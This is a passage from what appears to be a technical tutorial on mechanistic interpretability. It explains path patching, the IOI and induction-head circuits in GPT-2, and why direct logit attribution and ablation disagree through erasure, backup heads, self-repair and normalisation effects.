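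$$G(x) = f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x$$

The input $x$ appears four times, once for each route through the network. We can give each occurrence its own label:

$$G(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

Here $x_0$ goes straight to the output, $x_1$ goes through $f_0$ only, $x_2$ through $f_1$ only, and $x_3$ through $f_0$ and then $f_1$. In terms of the computation graph, we have copied every part whose output goes to several places, so that each destination has a private copy. When all four labels hold the same value, the output is the same as before. The procedure is then:

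1. Run the model on the original and the counterfactual prompt.
2. Copy the computation graph so that each route has its own input.
3. Put the counterfactual input on the chosen routes and the original input on all the others.
4. Run the copied graph and compare its readout with the original one.

The number of routes doubles with every block, so GPT-2 small, with 24 blocks, has about 17 million routes even before we split the attention blocks into heads. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues put the same counterfactual input on every patched route, so the program can calculate each repeated expression once and reuse it instead of computing every route separately.

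### A worked example

Let $f_0(x) = 2x$ and $f_1(a) = \max(0, a-2)$. The original input is 1 and the counterfactual input is 0. On the original input, $f_1$ receives $2 + 1 = 3$ and returns 1, so the output is $1 + 2 + 1 = 4$. On the counterfactual input, the output is 0.

| Routes patched | $f_1$ receives | Output | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_0$ | 3 | 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 | 1 |
| $x_1$ | 3 | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 | 2 |
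| $x_2$ | 2 | 0 + 2 + 1 = 3 | 1 |
| $x_3$ | 1 | 0 + 2 + 1 = 3 | 1 |
| $x_2$ and $x_3$ | 0 | 0 + 2 + 1 = 3 | 1 |
| $x_1$ and $x_3$ | 1 | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 | 3 |
| All four | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Patching $x_1$ gives the direct effect of $f_0$, which is 2. Patching $x_3$ gives its indirect effect through $f_1$, which is 1. Patching both gives its total effect, 3, the only one of the three that activation patching would measure. As before, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total.

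The effects of the routes from $x_2$ and $x_3$ aren't additive, because these routes meet inside $f_1$ rather than in the final sum, and $f_1$ returns zero unless its input exceeds 2. Patching either route makes $f_1$ return zero, so patching the other as well doesn't reduce the output further. As a result, the drops from patching each of the four routes alone add up to 5, although the whole output is 4. Unlike DLA scores, the effects of individual routes therefore can't be treated as shares of the output.

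### Scoring a claim about routes

We can also use path patching to test an explanation. We list the routes that we believe matter and patch all the others. If the list is right, the output shouldn't change much. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues define the *average unexplained effect* of a hypothesis $H$ as

$$\text{AUE}(H) = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta\big(G(x),\, G_H(x, x')\big)\big]$$

where $x$ is the original input, $x'$ the counterfactual, $G_H$ the network with every unlisted route patched, and $\delta$ a measure of the difference between two outputs. The expectation is an average over many pairs of inputs. They compare this with the *average total effect* (ATE), which is the difference that results from patching every route:

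$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{AUE}(H)}{\text{ATE}}$$

To test the hypothesis that only $x_0$ and $x_1$ matter in the worked example, we patch $x_2$ and $x_3$. The output drops by 1 out of a possible 4, so the hypothesis explains 75%. Adding $x_2$ to the hypothesis doesn't help, because patching $x_3$ still switches $f_1$ off. The hypothesis reaches 100% only if it also includes $x_2$ and $x_3$.

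A high score shows that the listed routes are sufficient, but the list may still be incomplete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a network that takes a majority vote among identical parts. Any list containing a majority of the parts fully explains the output, even though the network also uses the others.

### Tracing the IOI circuit backwards

Wang and colleagues used path patching to find the 26 heads in their explanation of the IOI task. They first looked for heads that directly affect the logits of GPT-2 small, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on back towards the input. They used their three-name prompts as the counterfactuals.

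Path patching measures the route from a sender head to a receiver by running the model four times. The first two runs store the activations on the original and counterfactual prompts. The third run uses the original prompt, but replaces the sender's output with its counterfactual output and freezes every other head at its original output. This run records the resulting input to the receiver. The fourth run uses the original prompt again with the recorded input inserted at the receiver, and everything after the receiver responds normally. The resulting drop in the logit difference measures the importance of the route. MLPs aren't frozen in the third run, so the sender's signal may reach the receiver through them.

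The receiver can be a single input of an attention head. A head computes a *query* at the position it writes to, and a *key* and a *value* at every position it can read from. The match between the query and each key determines the attention weights, which the head uses to average the values. Wang and colleagues patched these inputs separately. The table lists the main heads they found, where 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

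| Receiver | Heads found | Name of the group | Reads from | Writes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Name movers | "Alice" | "to" |
| Logits | 10.7, 11.10 | Negative name movers | "Alice" | "to" |
| Queries of the name movers | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | S-inhibition heads | Second "Bob" | "to" |
| Values of the S-inhibition heads | 0.1, 3.0 | Duplicate-token heads | First "Bob" | Second "Bob" |
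| Values of the S-inhibition heads | 5.5, 6.9 | Induction heads | "went" | Second "Bob" |
| Keys of the induction heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Previous-token heads | First "Bob" | "went" |

Only a few late heads had a large effect on the logits. Patching three of them, the name movers, lowered the logit difference sharply. On average, the name movers give 59% of their attention to the correct name, and the more they attend to a name, the more they raise its logit. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would output if it attended fully to a given name. For the name movers, that name was among the top five tokens by logit in over 95% of samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers also attend to names, but lower the logits of those names.

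**S-inhibition heads.** Name movers need to attend to "Alice" rather than "Bob". Wang and colleagues looked for the cause of this preference in the name movers' queries, because "Alice" comes too early in the sentence for its keys to contain much about the task. When they patched the routes from all four S-inhibition heads to these queries, the name movers attended more to the first "Bob" and less to "Alice". The "S" stands for subject, the name these heads steer attention away from.

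Wang and colleagues then patched these heads' whole outputs with values from specially constructed prompts, to test whether the heads signal which name is repeated or where it first occurred. Reversing the information about position changed the average logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model favoured the wrong name. Reversing the information about the name lowered the difference only to 1.77. The heads therefore mainly pass on a position, and the name movers avoid the name at that position.

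**Earlier heads.** That position comes from the second "Bob", where duplicate-token heads attend to the earlier "Bob". Induction heads find the same position indirectly. Previous-token heads store at "went" the information that the preceding token was "Bob", and induction heads at the second "Bob" use this information to attend to "went". Three more heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, have weaker or less regular attention patterns and influence the keys of the S-inhibition heads. The remaining eight of the 26 heads are backup name movers, which take over when the main ones are missing.

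Replacing every head outside the circuit with its average on the three-name prompts left a logit difference of 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the correct name as well should confuse it. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Alice had a good day" before the last clause, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an extra sentence about Bob instead, the error rate was 0.4%. However, the circuit isn't complete. A search found sets of its heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, by up to 3.09 in the logit difference.

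*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites later work showing that the circuit fails systematically on some harmless inputs, and that circuits traced separately for each prompt fall into several families. So the 26 heads are best understood as an explanation of average behaviour on a particular set of sentence templates.

The 87% figure is also a test of the list of heads rather than the routes in the table, because all the connections among the 26 heads stay intact. In experiments on a copying task, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping all the outgoing connections of the selected components made circuits look up to 85 percentage points more accurate than keeping only the selected connections.

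### How much the standard account of induction heads explains

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the routes themselves. Given "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", GPT-2 confidently predicts "athan", because that token followed "N" earlier. In the standard account, from Elhage and colleagues, a previous-token head records at "athan" that the token before it was "N". An induction head at the second "N" finds this record and copies "athan" to the output.

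The experiment used a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. Head 0.0 is a previous-token head, and heads 1.5 and 1.6 are induction heads. The experiment measured the model's loss on each token in 100,000 held-out web texts. This loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A score of 0% corresponds to patching every route through the two induction heads, which changed the loss by 0.702 per token on average.

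The initial hypothesis was that an induction head's value depends only on the token it copies, its query only on the current token, and its key only on what the previous-token head supplies. Tested separately, these three parts explained 64.1%, 48.7% and 53.3%. Together they explained only 28.2%, because testing them together means patching every route that any one of them excludes.

| Hypothesis | Routes added | Proportion explained |
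|---|---|---|
| Initial | | 28.2% |
| Positional | First-layer heads reading the token at their own position | 48.6% |
| Long | Up to three tokens of context in keys and queries | 55.2% |
| Final | Routes for copying regardless of context by head 1.5 | 73.5% |

The first refinement was based on attention patterns, which showed that several first-layer heads attend partly to their own position. These heads write a transformed copy of the token there, which the induction heads could read in addition to the original. Adding these routes raised the score to 86.2% for values and 72.6% for queries, but only to 55.8% for keys, which suggested that the keys depend on more than one earlier token. Allowing three tokens of context, to test whether the model matches longer patterns, raised the combined score to 55.2%.

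For the last refinement, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues looked at individual tokens where the patched model's loss differed from the original model's. One text mentions the "Newport Folk Festival" and then the "Newport Jazz Festival". After the second "Newport", the original model predicts "Folk", while the patched model is less likely to copy and so does better on "Jazz". Other examples suggested that head 1.5 also raises the probability of words that have already appeared, especially names, whatever the current token is. Adding the routes needed for this second function brought the score to 73.5%.

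A higher score doesn't by itself show that the added routes matter, since a hypothesis that includes every route scores 100% by definition. The difference between values and keys is more informative, because similar additions raised the score far more for one than for the other. The routes in the standard account are real, but they cover less than a third of what these two heads do on ordinary text.

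### Choosing the counterfactual prompt

Heimersheim and Nanda list several counterfactuals for the IOI task. Changing "Bob gave" to "Alice gave" alters both the correct name and its position, while swapping the first two names and keeping Bob as the giver alters only the position. They recommend small changes like these for finding out what a component tracks, and broad changes, such as substituting three unrelated names, for checking a finished explanation.

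The choice of which names to change in the prompt can determine which heads a search finds. When Zhang and Nanda changed only the second occurrence of the subject, patched whole heads and measured the logit difference, they detected three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers. When they changed the two names in the first clause instead, almost all of the methods they tried found all three name movers.

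Instead of writing a second prompt, one can add random noise to the embeddings of the important tokens, but this can disrupt much more than the property under study. On ordinary IOI prompts, name movers put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. With noise, they split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the values of the S-inhibition heads fully recovered the logit difference when a name had been changed, but only about half of it when noise had been added. Zhang and Nanda conclude that noise puts the model in a state unlike any in normal use, and they recommend replacing tokens instead.

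Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compared the two methods to learn what individual heads do. They gave GPT-2 short prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-" and measured how each of its 144 heads affected the next token. The model put 88.1% of its probability on numbers. Corrupting the input to head 5.6 with noise lowered this to 82.5%, and doing the same to head 6.1 lowered it to 83.9%. Replacing each head's output with its output for a different number left the probability at 88.0% and 88.3%, respectively. These two heads therefore seem to help the model recognise that it has read a number, without affecting which number comes next.

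To find the heads that do use the number, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues added heads to the hypothesis one at a time, in order of their individual effects. Heads 9.1 and 8.8 accounted for 72.8% of the effect, and eight heads accounted for 98.0%. These figures apply to a narrow set of prompts that differ only in the number.

The result also depends on whether all the patched routes use the same counterfactual prompt. Suppose three heads compute the same thing and a later component averages them. If all three use one counterfactual, the average is a value the model could produce, but if each uses a different one, the average is a mixture that may never occur in normal use. With a shared counterfactual, two routes that always cancel also have little measured effect when patched together, even though each looks important alone.

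### Choosing the metric

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend the logit difference for most searches, because components add to it directly. The same change in logit difference affects the probability by different amounts depending on where it starts. If only two answers are possible, adding 2 to the logit difference raises the probability of the correct one from 50% to 88%, but from 98% to only 99.7%. Accuracy is worse for finding components, since it doesn't change until a patch changes the top answer.

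Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the correct answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the correct name had an average probability of 0.03 in the counterfactual run. Restoring a negative name mover could therefore lower it by 0.03 at most, which was barely enough to reach their detection threshold. Head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022 and so went undetected, but measuring the logit difference detected it.

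The logit difference can also mislead, because a patch that simply breaks the model may look like a partial recovery. Suppose the counterfactual run favours "Bob" with a logit difference of −3, as in the earlier example. Breaking the model may move the difference to 0, which looks like a recovery of 0.5 even though the patch has restored no information about "Alice". Checking the two logits separately can expose this, because the logit of "Bob" will have fallen but the logit of "Alice" will not have risen.

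Averages can hide opposing errors, as they can with DLA scores. Wang and colleagues compared the average logit difference of the circuit with that of the full model, so errors in opposite directions on different prompts could cancel. The average unexplained effect avoids this by measuring the size of the error on each prompt before averaging. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues recommend such measures, including the *KL divergence*, which compares the model's whole probability distribution before and after the patch, but the explanation then has to account for changes that may be unrelated to the task.

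### The two directions of patching

*Noising* puts counterfactual values into a run on the original prompt to see what breaks the behaviour. *Denoising* does the reverse, putting original values into a run on the counterfactual prompt to see what restores the behaviour. Wang and colleagues mostly used noising to trace the IOI circuit, while the three runs that Zhang and Nanda describe are an example of denoising.

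The two directions can give opposite answers about the same route. In the worked example, $f_1(a) = \max(0, a-2)$ behaves like an AND gate, since it needs both of its inputs. If we replace it with $f_1(a) = \min(1, a)$, either input is enough, as in an OR gate. The network's output is still 4 on the original input and 0 on the counterfactual. The table shows how much the output falls under noising and rises under denoising:

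| Routes patched | AND: noising | AND: denoising | OR: noising | OR: denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $x_3$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $x_2$ and $x_3$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A search that patches one route at a time will therefore miss both inputs of an OR gate if it uses noising, and both inputs of an AND gate if it uses denoising. Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as testing whether a component is necessary, and denoising as testing whether it is sufficient. Denoising a late component alone can restore the behaviour even if earlier components matter, because its stored output already reflects all the earlier processing.

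Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use the disagreement between noising and denoising to classify connections. They search for a circuit with each method, then treat connections found only by noising as parts of AND gates, connections found only by denoising as parts of OR gates, and connections found by both as making independent contributions that add up.

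They tested this classification on the IOI task in GPT-2 small by removing one or two connections into the same component. Removing two did about as much damage as removing one for AND gates, but much more for additive connections. For OR gates, removing one did little damage. The AND gates typically combined heads with different functions, while the OR gates almost always combined heads with the same function. The labels are reliable only if the two searches return about the same number of connections. Circuits found by combining both directions reproduced the model's behaviour no better than circuits found by noising alone, though removing the combined circuits did more damage.

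### What the other components do during the test

A path patching result also depends on which other components are allowed to respond to the patch. Wang and colleagues froze all the other heads so that a signal couldn't reach the receiver through a third head. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a "total-effect" version without this freezing. Its score for a pair of heads includes routes through any components between them, so, as the paper notes, a high score doesn't show that the two heads communicate directly.

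Freezing can also separate the effects of different kinds of route. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) replaces a model's whole internal state and then repeats the test with the attention weights held fixed. About 90% of the effect remains, so most of it doesn't depend on changes in where the heads attend.

A route may carry a strong signal that isn't specific to the component sending it, and only a control can show this. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) study why models abandon a correct answer after a hint such as "I think the answer is B" in *Many Biases, One Circuit*. They first used activation patching to reset eight heads to their outputs on the prompt without the hint. In three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, this reversed between 69% and 92% of the changed answers, compared with at most 8% for random sets of eight heads.

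Gupta and colleagues then tested a route in the smaller Gemma-2-2b. It runs from "reader" heads, which attend to the suggested letter, to "writer" heads, which influence the answer. The writers passed on the readers' effect, but they also passed on the effect of three random heads from the same layers. So there is good evidence that a small group of heads matters, but not that the readers have a dedicated route to the writers.

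### The cost in forward passes

For one pair of prompts, patching each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small takes 146 forward passes, two to store the activations and one for each head. Path patching from every head to one set of receivers takes up to 290, because each sender needs two passes instead of one. If the receiver is the end of the residual stream, the second pass is unnecessary because only the logits remain to be recomputed.

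Testing every route between two heads would take far more computation. There are 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, and each receiver has a query, a key and a value, which makes 28,512 routes and about 57,000 passes for each pair of prompts. Wang and colleagues averaged their results over more than 200 pairs of prompts. Working backwards from the logits avoids most of this computation, because only the heads found at one step become receivers at the next. But if a search misses a head, it may also miss the earlier heads that act through it.

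Researchers still use this kind of search. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) uses path patching to identify four successive groups of heads that track objects in a story. *APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) automates the backward search in models of up to 7 billion parameters. A head becomes a receiver if its effect is at least a chosen number of standard deviations from the average.

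To save time, Andersen and colleagues first discard heads that look unimportant based on their weights and activations. This shrinks the search by 56% on average and reduces the computation by 60% to 93%. However, pruning can discard a head that the search would have found. In GPT-2 small, their own pruning method kept an average of 86% of the heads that full path patching identified, so they combine its selection with that of a second method before they start patching. Estimating the effects from gradients instead requires less computation, with only two forward passes and one backward pass according to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025).

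## When direct attribution and intervention disagree

A component's DLA score can be a poor guide to the effect of ablating it. McGrath and colleagues compared the two measures for every layer of Chinchilla 7B. DLA gave the larger number for most prompts and layers, and the two measures had little correlation outside the late layers. The researchers had expected ablation to give the larger numbers, because removing a layer should also disrupt the later layers that depend on it.

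A gap can arise because later components respond to the ablation by writing something different, or because the normalisation scale changes. Suppose ablation reduces a component's own contribution from $C$ to zero. The drop in the readout is then

$$D = C - \sum_j \Delta_j - N$$

where $\Delta_j$ is the change in the DLA score of a later component $j$, measured at the original scale, and $N$ is the change in the readout due to the new scale.

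In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) define self-repair as $C - D$. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit ($C$), but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2 ($D$), the self-repair is 0.3. Despite its name, this quantity includes anything that makes $D$ smaller than $C$, even if no other component has taken over the head's function.

### Indirect influence

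If the drop is much larger than the score, the component affects the logits mainly through later components. The S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit aren't among the few heads with a large direct effect on the logits, but reversing the position they signal makes the model favour the wrong name. When we ablate a component like this, the later components that depend on it lose some of their own DLA, so the sum of the $\Delta_j$ is negative.

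A large drop after an ablation doesn't prove that the model normally relies on the component for the task, because the replacement may have disrupted later components. Rushing and Nanda use the term "downstream breakage" when later components perform worse after an ablation, which can happen because they relied on the ablated component or because the replacement disrupted them. Repeating the ablation with values from a matched counterfactual prompt makes such disruption less likely.

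### Erasure

A later component can also remove what an earlier one wrote, which is called *erasure*. Both components then get large DLA scores with opposite signs, although together they add little to the readout.

*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* documents a case in gelu-4l, a small transformer with four layers. Head 0.2 writes a vector $b$ to the residual stream in the first layer. To find out how much of $b$ remains at later points, the study projects the stream $x$ onto it:

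$$\text{projection ratio} = \frac{x \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

A ratio of 1 means $b$ is fully present, and 0 means it is gone. Across 300 prompts from the training data, the median ratio stayed at about 1 until the end of layer 1 and fell to about 0 after the attention block of layer 2. Six heads in that block write in the opposite direction to $b$. The median of their summed ratios was −0.903, so they remove about 90% of $b$.

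The study tested whether these six heads write in that direction regardless of what head 0.2 does. It subtracted $b$ from the input that layer 2's heads use to compute their values, but left $b$ in place for every other component. The six heads stopped removing $b$, and much of it remained in the stream after layer 2, so the removal depends on head 0.2's output.

The study then constructed four prompts to show how DLA can mislead. After "I went to university at Michigan", the model's top two predictions were "State" and "University", with a logit difference of 1.89. Head 0.2 had a sizeable DLA score for this difference, but the score hardly changed when the study replaced the head's input with unrelated text of the same length. The head seems to encode position, so it can't be using the word "Michigan" to choose "State". The same replacement greatly changed the scores of the heads with the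 highest DLA on each prompt. The study chose these prompts because they were misleading, so they don't show how often the problem occurs.

A broader test used about 30,000 positions in ordinary training text. The correlation between head 0.2's DLA and the combined DLA of the six heads was only −0.159, probably because these heads also do unrelated work. The correlation was −0.716 for the part of their output computed from $b$. Looking for pairs of opposite DLA scores can therefore miss erasure.

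Direct attribution can also suggest that one head is erasing another's output when it isn't. A third, earlier component might cause one head to raise a logit and another to lower it, without either head responding to the other. We can check by ablating the earlier of the two heads. If the later head was erasing the earlier head's output, its negative score will move towards zero.

When a later component erases part of an earlier one's output, removing the earlier component lowers the logit by less than its direct attribution score. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, one component adds $x$ to a logit and a later one subtracts $0.7x$ in response. Removing the first component also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. They call this *anti-erasure*. No other component has taken over the removed component's function. A component can still matter even if its output is completely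 erased, because other components can read the output before that happens.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Sometimes a later component does contribute more after an ablation. The best-known example is the backup name movers in the IOI circuit. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three main name movers from GPT-2 small. The average logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct logit attribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

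To check that this rise mattered, they removed the name movers again but froze the backups at their original outputs. The logit difference was 0.57 lower than when the backups could respond. This drop is about half the 1.11 that the backups had gained in DLA, perhaps because other components compensated for the freezing.

Gong and colleagues also found that ranking heads by their change in DLA identified the backups well, with an AUROC of 0.971 (0.5 is chance). The best attribution method they applied to the intact model reached only 0.665. However, the comparison favours the change in DLA because that measure closely resembles the method originally used to identify the backups.

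Their own method measures the effect of ablating each head before and after removing the name movers, and ranks the heads by how much the effect grows. It doesn't require choosing an output direction. The ranking scored 0.941. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the score fell to 0.40, slightly worse than chance. The backups therefore respond to the loss of the name movers in particular.

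McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour in whole layers and named it the *Hydra effect*, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. They calculated every layer's DLA for the model's top prediction, ablated one attention layer, and recalculated the scores. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 greatly increased the contribution of attention layer 20. The contributions of the other attention layers hardly changed, but many later MLPs that had been lowering the top prediction's logit lowered it less.

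They then did this for every layer on all their factual prompts and added up the changes in the later layers' DLA. Compensation was strongest at the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. It was most predictable after ablating layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance in the later layers' changes in DLA. However, almost all the response at that layer came from MLPs that reduced their erasure. The 70% figure also combines both kinds of response, so it doesn't measure backup behaviour alone.

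A toy model from the same study shows why the distinction matters. Suppose a component contributes $x$ and a later component contributes $f$, so the readout is $x + f$:

| | $f$ before ablation | $f$ after ablation | Readout before | Readout after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete erasure | $-x$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect backup | 0 | $x$ | $x$ | $x$ |

In both rows, the first component has a DLA score of $x$ and ablating it has no effect. But in the backup case it supplies the whole readout, while in the erasure case its contribution doesn't reach the output.

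The Hydra effect also showed that a model can learn backups without *dropout*, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. Wang and colleagues had suggested that GPT-2 learned its backups because of dropout, but Chinchilla 7B compensates for missing layers even though its developers trained it without dropout.

### Self-repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair outside such narrow tasks by ablating individual heads in several model families on ordinary text. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured the logit of the correct next token. The models showed self-repair when many of the later-layer heads were ablated, but its size varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model overcompensated, so ablating a helpful head raised the correct token's logit.

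Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed self-repair. This model runs each layer's attention block and MLP in parallel, so no component comes after these heads, and only the final normalisation can change in response to their output.

A small change in the normalisation scale is enough to make direct attribution and intervention disagree. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15 and a head directly contributes 0.5 of it. If the scale stayed fixed, removing the head would lower the logit to 14.5. If removing the head also shrinks the residual stream, so that normalisation makes every remaining contribution 2% larger, the logit becomes 14.79. The logit then drops by only 0.21, because the rescaling adds back 0.29.

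Ablating a head tends to shrink the residual stream because the head's output often points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, especially when several components promote the same token. One head in Pythia-160M was tested on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Replacing its output with one from other text shrank the stream 91% of the time, mean ablation did so 99% of the time, and zero ablation always did.

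Normalisation made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on such tokens, averaged over many layers. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough indication. To avoid extreme values, they limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 before averaging. In places they also describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.

Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 eliminates the errors that the frozen scale causes in DLA, and the fine-tuning involved doesn't explain this alone. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, a control model fine-tuned equally but with LayerNorm kept still had an average gap of 58% between DLA and the exact direct effect.

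Rushing and Nanda also traced some self-repair to individual neurons in the last MLP. When one late head in Llama-7B was ablated, the neuron that compensated most restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases, although the layer has 11,008 neurons. Many of the important neurons had been erasing the head's contribution and erased less after the ablation. The important neurons differed between prompts, and many other neurons made small changes that largely cancelled out. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

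### Treating every ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent self-repair has a single explanation. In their account, some later components always oppose an earlier component in proportion to its signal. Ablating the earlier component weakens that signal and so reduces the opposition, which looks like self-repair.

Researchers asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. The readout was the average logit of the tokens for the correct answer minus the average for the incorrect answer. In each model, the researchers identified one or two MLP neurons as the *core*. Replacing the core's activations with those from the partner statement reduced the readout by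 53% to 57%.

**The dose axis.** Let $a$ be a core neuron's activation on a statement, $a'$ its activation on the partner, and $m$ the midpoint between them. Setting the activation to $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m-v)}{a'-a}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 sets it halfway between its values on the two statements, and −1 replaces its value with the one from the partner statement. The dose measures how much of the original signal remains, so a higher dose means a weaker intervention.

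Suppose the activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. Here are the doses for several replacement values:

| Activation set to | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 0 | −2 | 2 |

Here, zero ablation goes beyond a full swap on the true statement and doubles the original signal on the false one, so it doesn't simply remove the signal. Mean ablation gives a dose of 0 if the average is 4, but for another pair with activations of 3.5 and 2.5, the same average gives doses of 2 and −2. In the actual experiments, mean ablation produced doses as large as 5.1 in magnitude. If the replacement activation comes from a similar statement, resample ablation gives a dose near 1 or −1, depending on whether that similar statement is true or false.

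**The affine law.** To measure a later component's contribution at each dose, Ahmad and colleagues replaced its activation with its value on the partner statement, where they had set the core to the corresponding dose. They recorded how much the readout fell. A positive result means that the component supports the correct answer, and a negative one that it opposes it. They describe the contribution of component $r$ with a straight line:

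$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is the contribution when the core gives no information about whether the statement is true, and the slope $\gamma_r$ measures how the contribution depends on the core. $\text{own}_r$ can differ between true and false statements, but the slope is assumed to be the same for both. A component with a negative slope is a *counterweight*, and one with a positive slope is a *relay*.

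For one counterweight in Mistral's layer 31, the fitted values are about −0.39 for $\text{own}_r$ and −0.40 for $\gamma_r$, so it lowers the readout by 0.79 in the unmodified model, by 0.39 at a dose of 0, and hardly at all after a full swap. If ablating the core happened to give a dose of 0, this neuron's contribution would increase by 0.40. The neuron would still lower the readout, but we might mistake the increase for a sign that it had started to raise it.

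**How well the law holds.** Ahmad and colleagues chose the later components by their weights, looking for neurons and other directions that raise or lower the logits of words related to truth and falsehood. Of the 81 that could read the core's output, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays, though the proportions might be different for components chosen another way. The test concerned only the slope, so the count of 68 is evidence that the components depend on the core but not that they respond linearly.

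To test the shape of the responses separately, Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then measured the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance at these new doses, depending on the model, with a median error of 9% of each component's range. A curve through the same three points predicted the new measurements better, with about a sixth of the squared error after adjusting for measurement noise. The responses are therefore smooth and roughly straight, with some curvature. Beyond a full swap, they level off and the law no longer holds.

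The model's weights partly predict the size of the slope. The slope tends to be steeper when the direction a core neuron writes more closely matches the directions a later component reads, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. The match doesn't indicate whether the component is a counterweight or a relay.

**The IOI circuit.** Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-2 small, using name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Of the ten later heads in the published circuit, seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Head 10.7, a negative name mover, had a slope of −0.89, seven times the size of the next largest. Head 11.10, the other negative name mover, had a curved response that became nearly straight when they also controlled head 10.7. This suggests that head 11.10 receives much of the core's signal through head 10.7.

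### Where the accounts conflict

The dose account could explain some of the variation Rushing and Nanda saw, because replacing a head's output with one from random text gives a different dose each time. But Rushing and Nanda studied ordinary text, which has no natural partner prompts, while Ahmad and colleagues studied chosen components in two narrow tasks, so we don't yet know whether the same law holds more generally. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out components that stay inactive until an ablation switches them on.

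Rushing and Nanda tentatively propose that several heads can do the same job, and that the first to do it leaves less for the others. As evidence, they report that backup name movers start moving names when given the residual stream that the main name movers normally read. On this view, too, the ability to compensate exists before any ablation.

The IOI results of Gong and colleagues fit a gradual response better than a sudden switch. The backup heads already contributed 0.57 in the intact model, and their response grew as more name movers were removed. The dispute is therefore more about whether "backup" accurately describes what these heads normally do than about whether backups exist.

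The studies also seem to disagree about normalisation, but they measure different things:

| Study | Intervention | Share due to normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Rushing and Nanda | Replace one head's output with its output on unrelated text | About 30% of the head's direct effect |
| Gong and colleagues | Remove three name movers | About 20% of the growth in the backups' importance |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Swap the core's activations with those from a matched statement, or go further | At most 4.5% of the change in a counterweight's contribution |

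Rescaling changes every contribution by the same percentage. In the earlier example, a 2% increase added 0.29 to a logit of about 15, which made up for more than half of the missing head's 0.5. The same 2% would change the Mistral counterweight's contribution of −0.79 by only 0.016, or 4% of its 0.40 response to the core. Normalisation can therefore change the readout substantially while barely changing any one component's contribution.

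Deleting a component usually shortens the residual stream vector, whereas swapping replaces the component's signal with another. In Gemma and Qwen, large swaps lengthened the vector on true statements, which reduced the remaining contributions. The 4.5% limit comes from three prominent counterweights in three models, and Ahmad and colleagues say it doesn't apply to deletions. They recommend freezing the scale when deleting a component, as do Rushing and Nanda.

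### Building a circuit from individual scores

Interactions between components also cause problems when researchers use individual scores to select a circuit. In *Explaining the Explainer*, van Breda and Acar (2026) studied a transformer that performs symbolic regression, which means finding a formula that fits numerical data. They looked for the components that make the model write a particular operator, such as sine.

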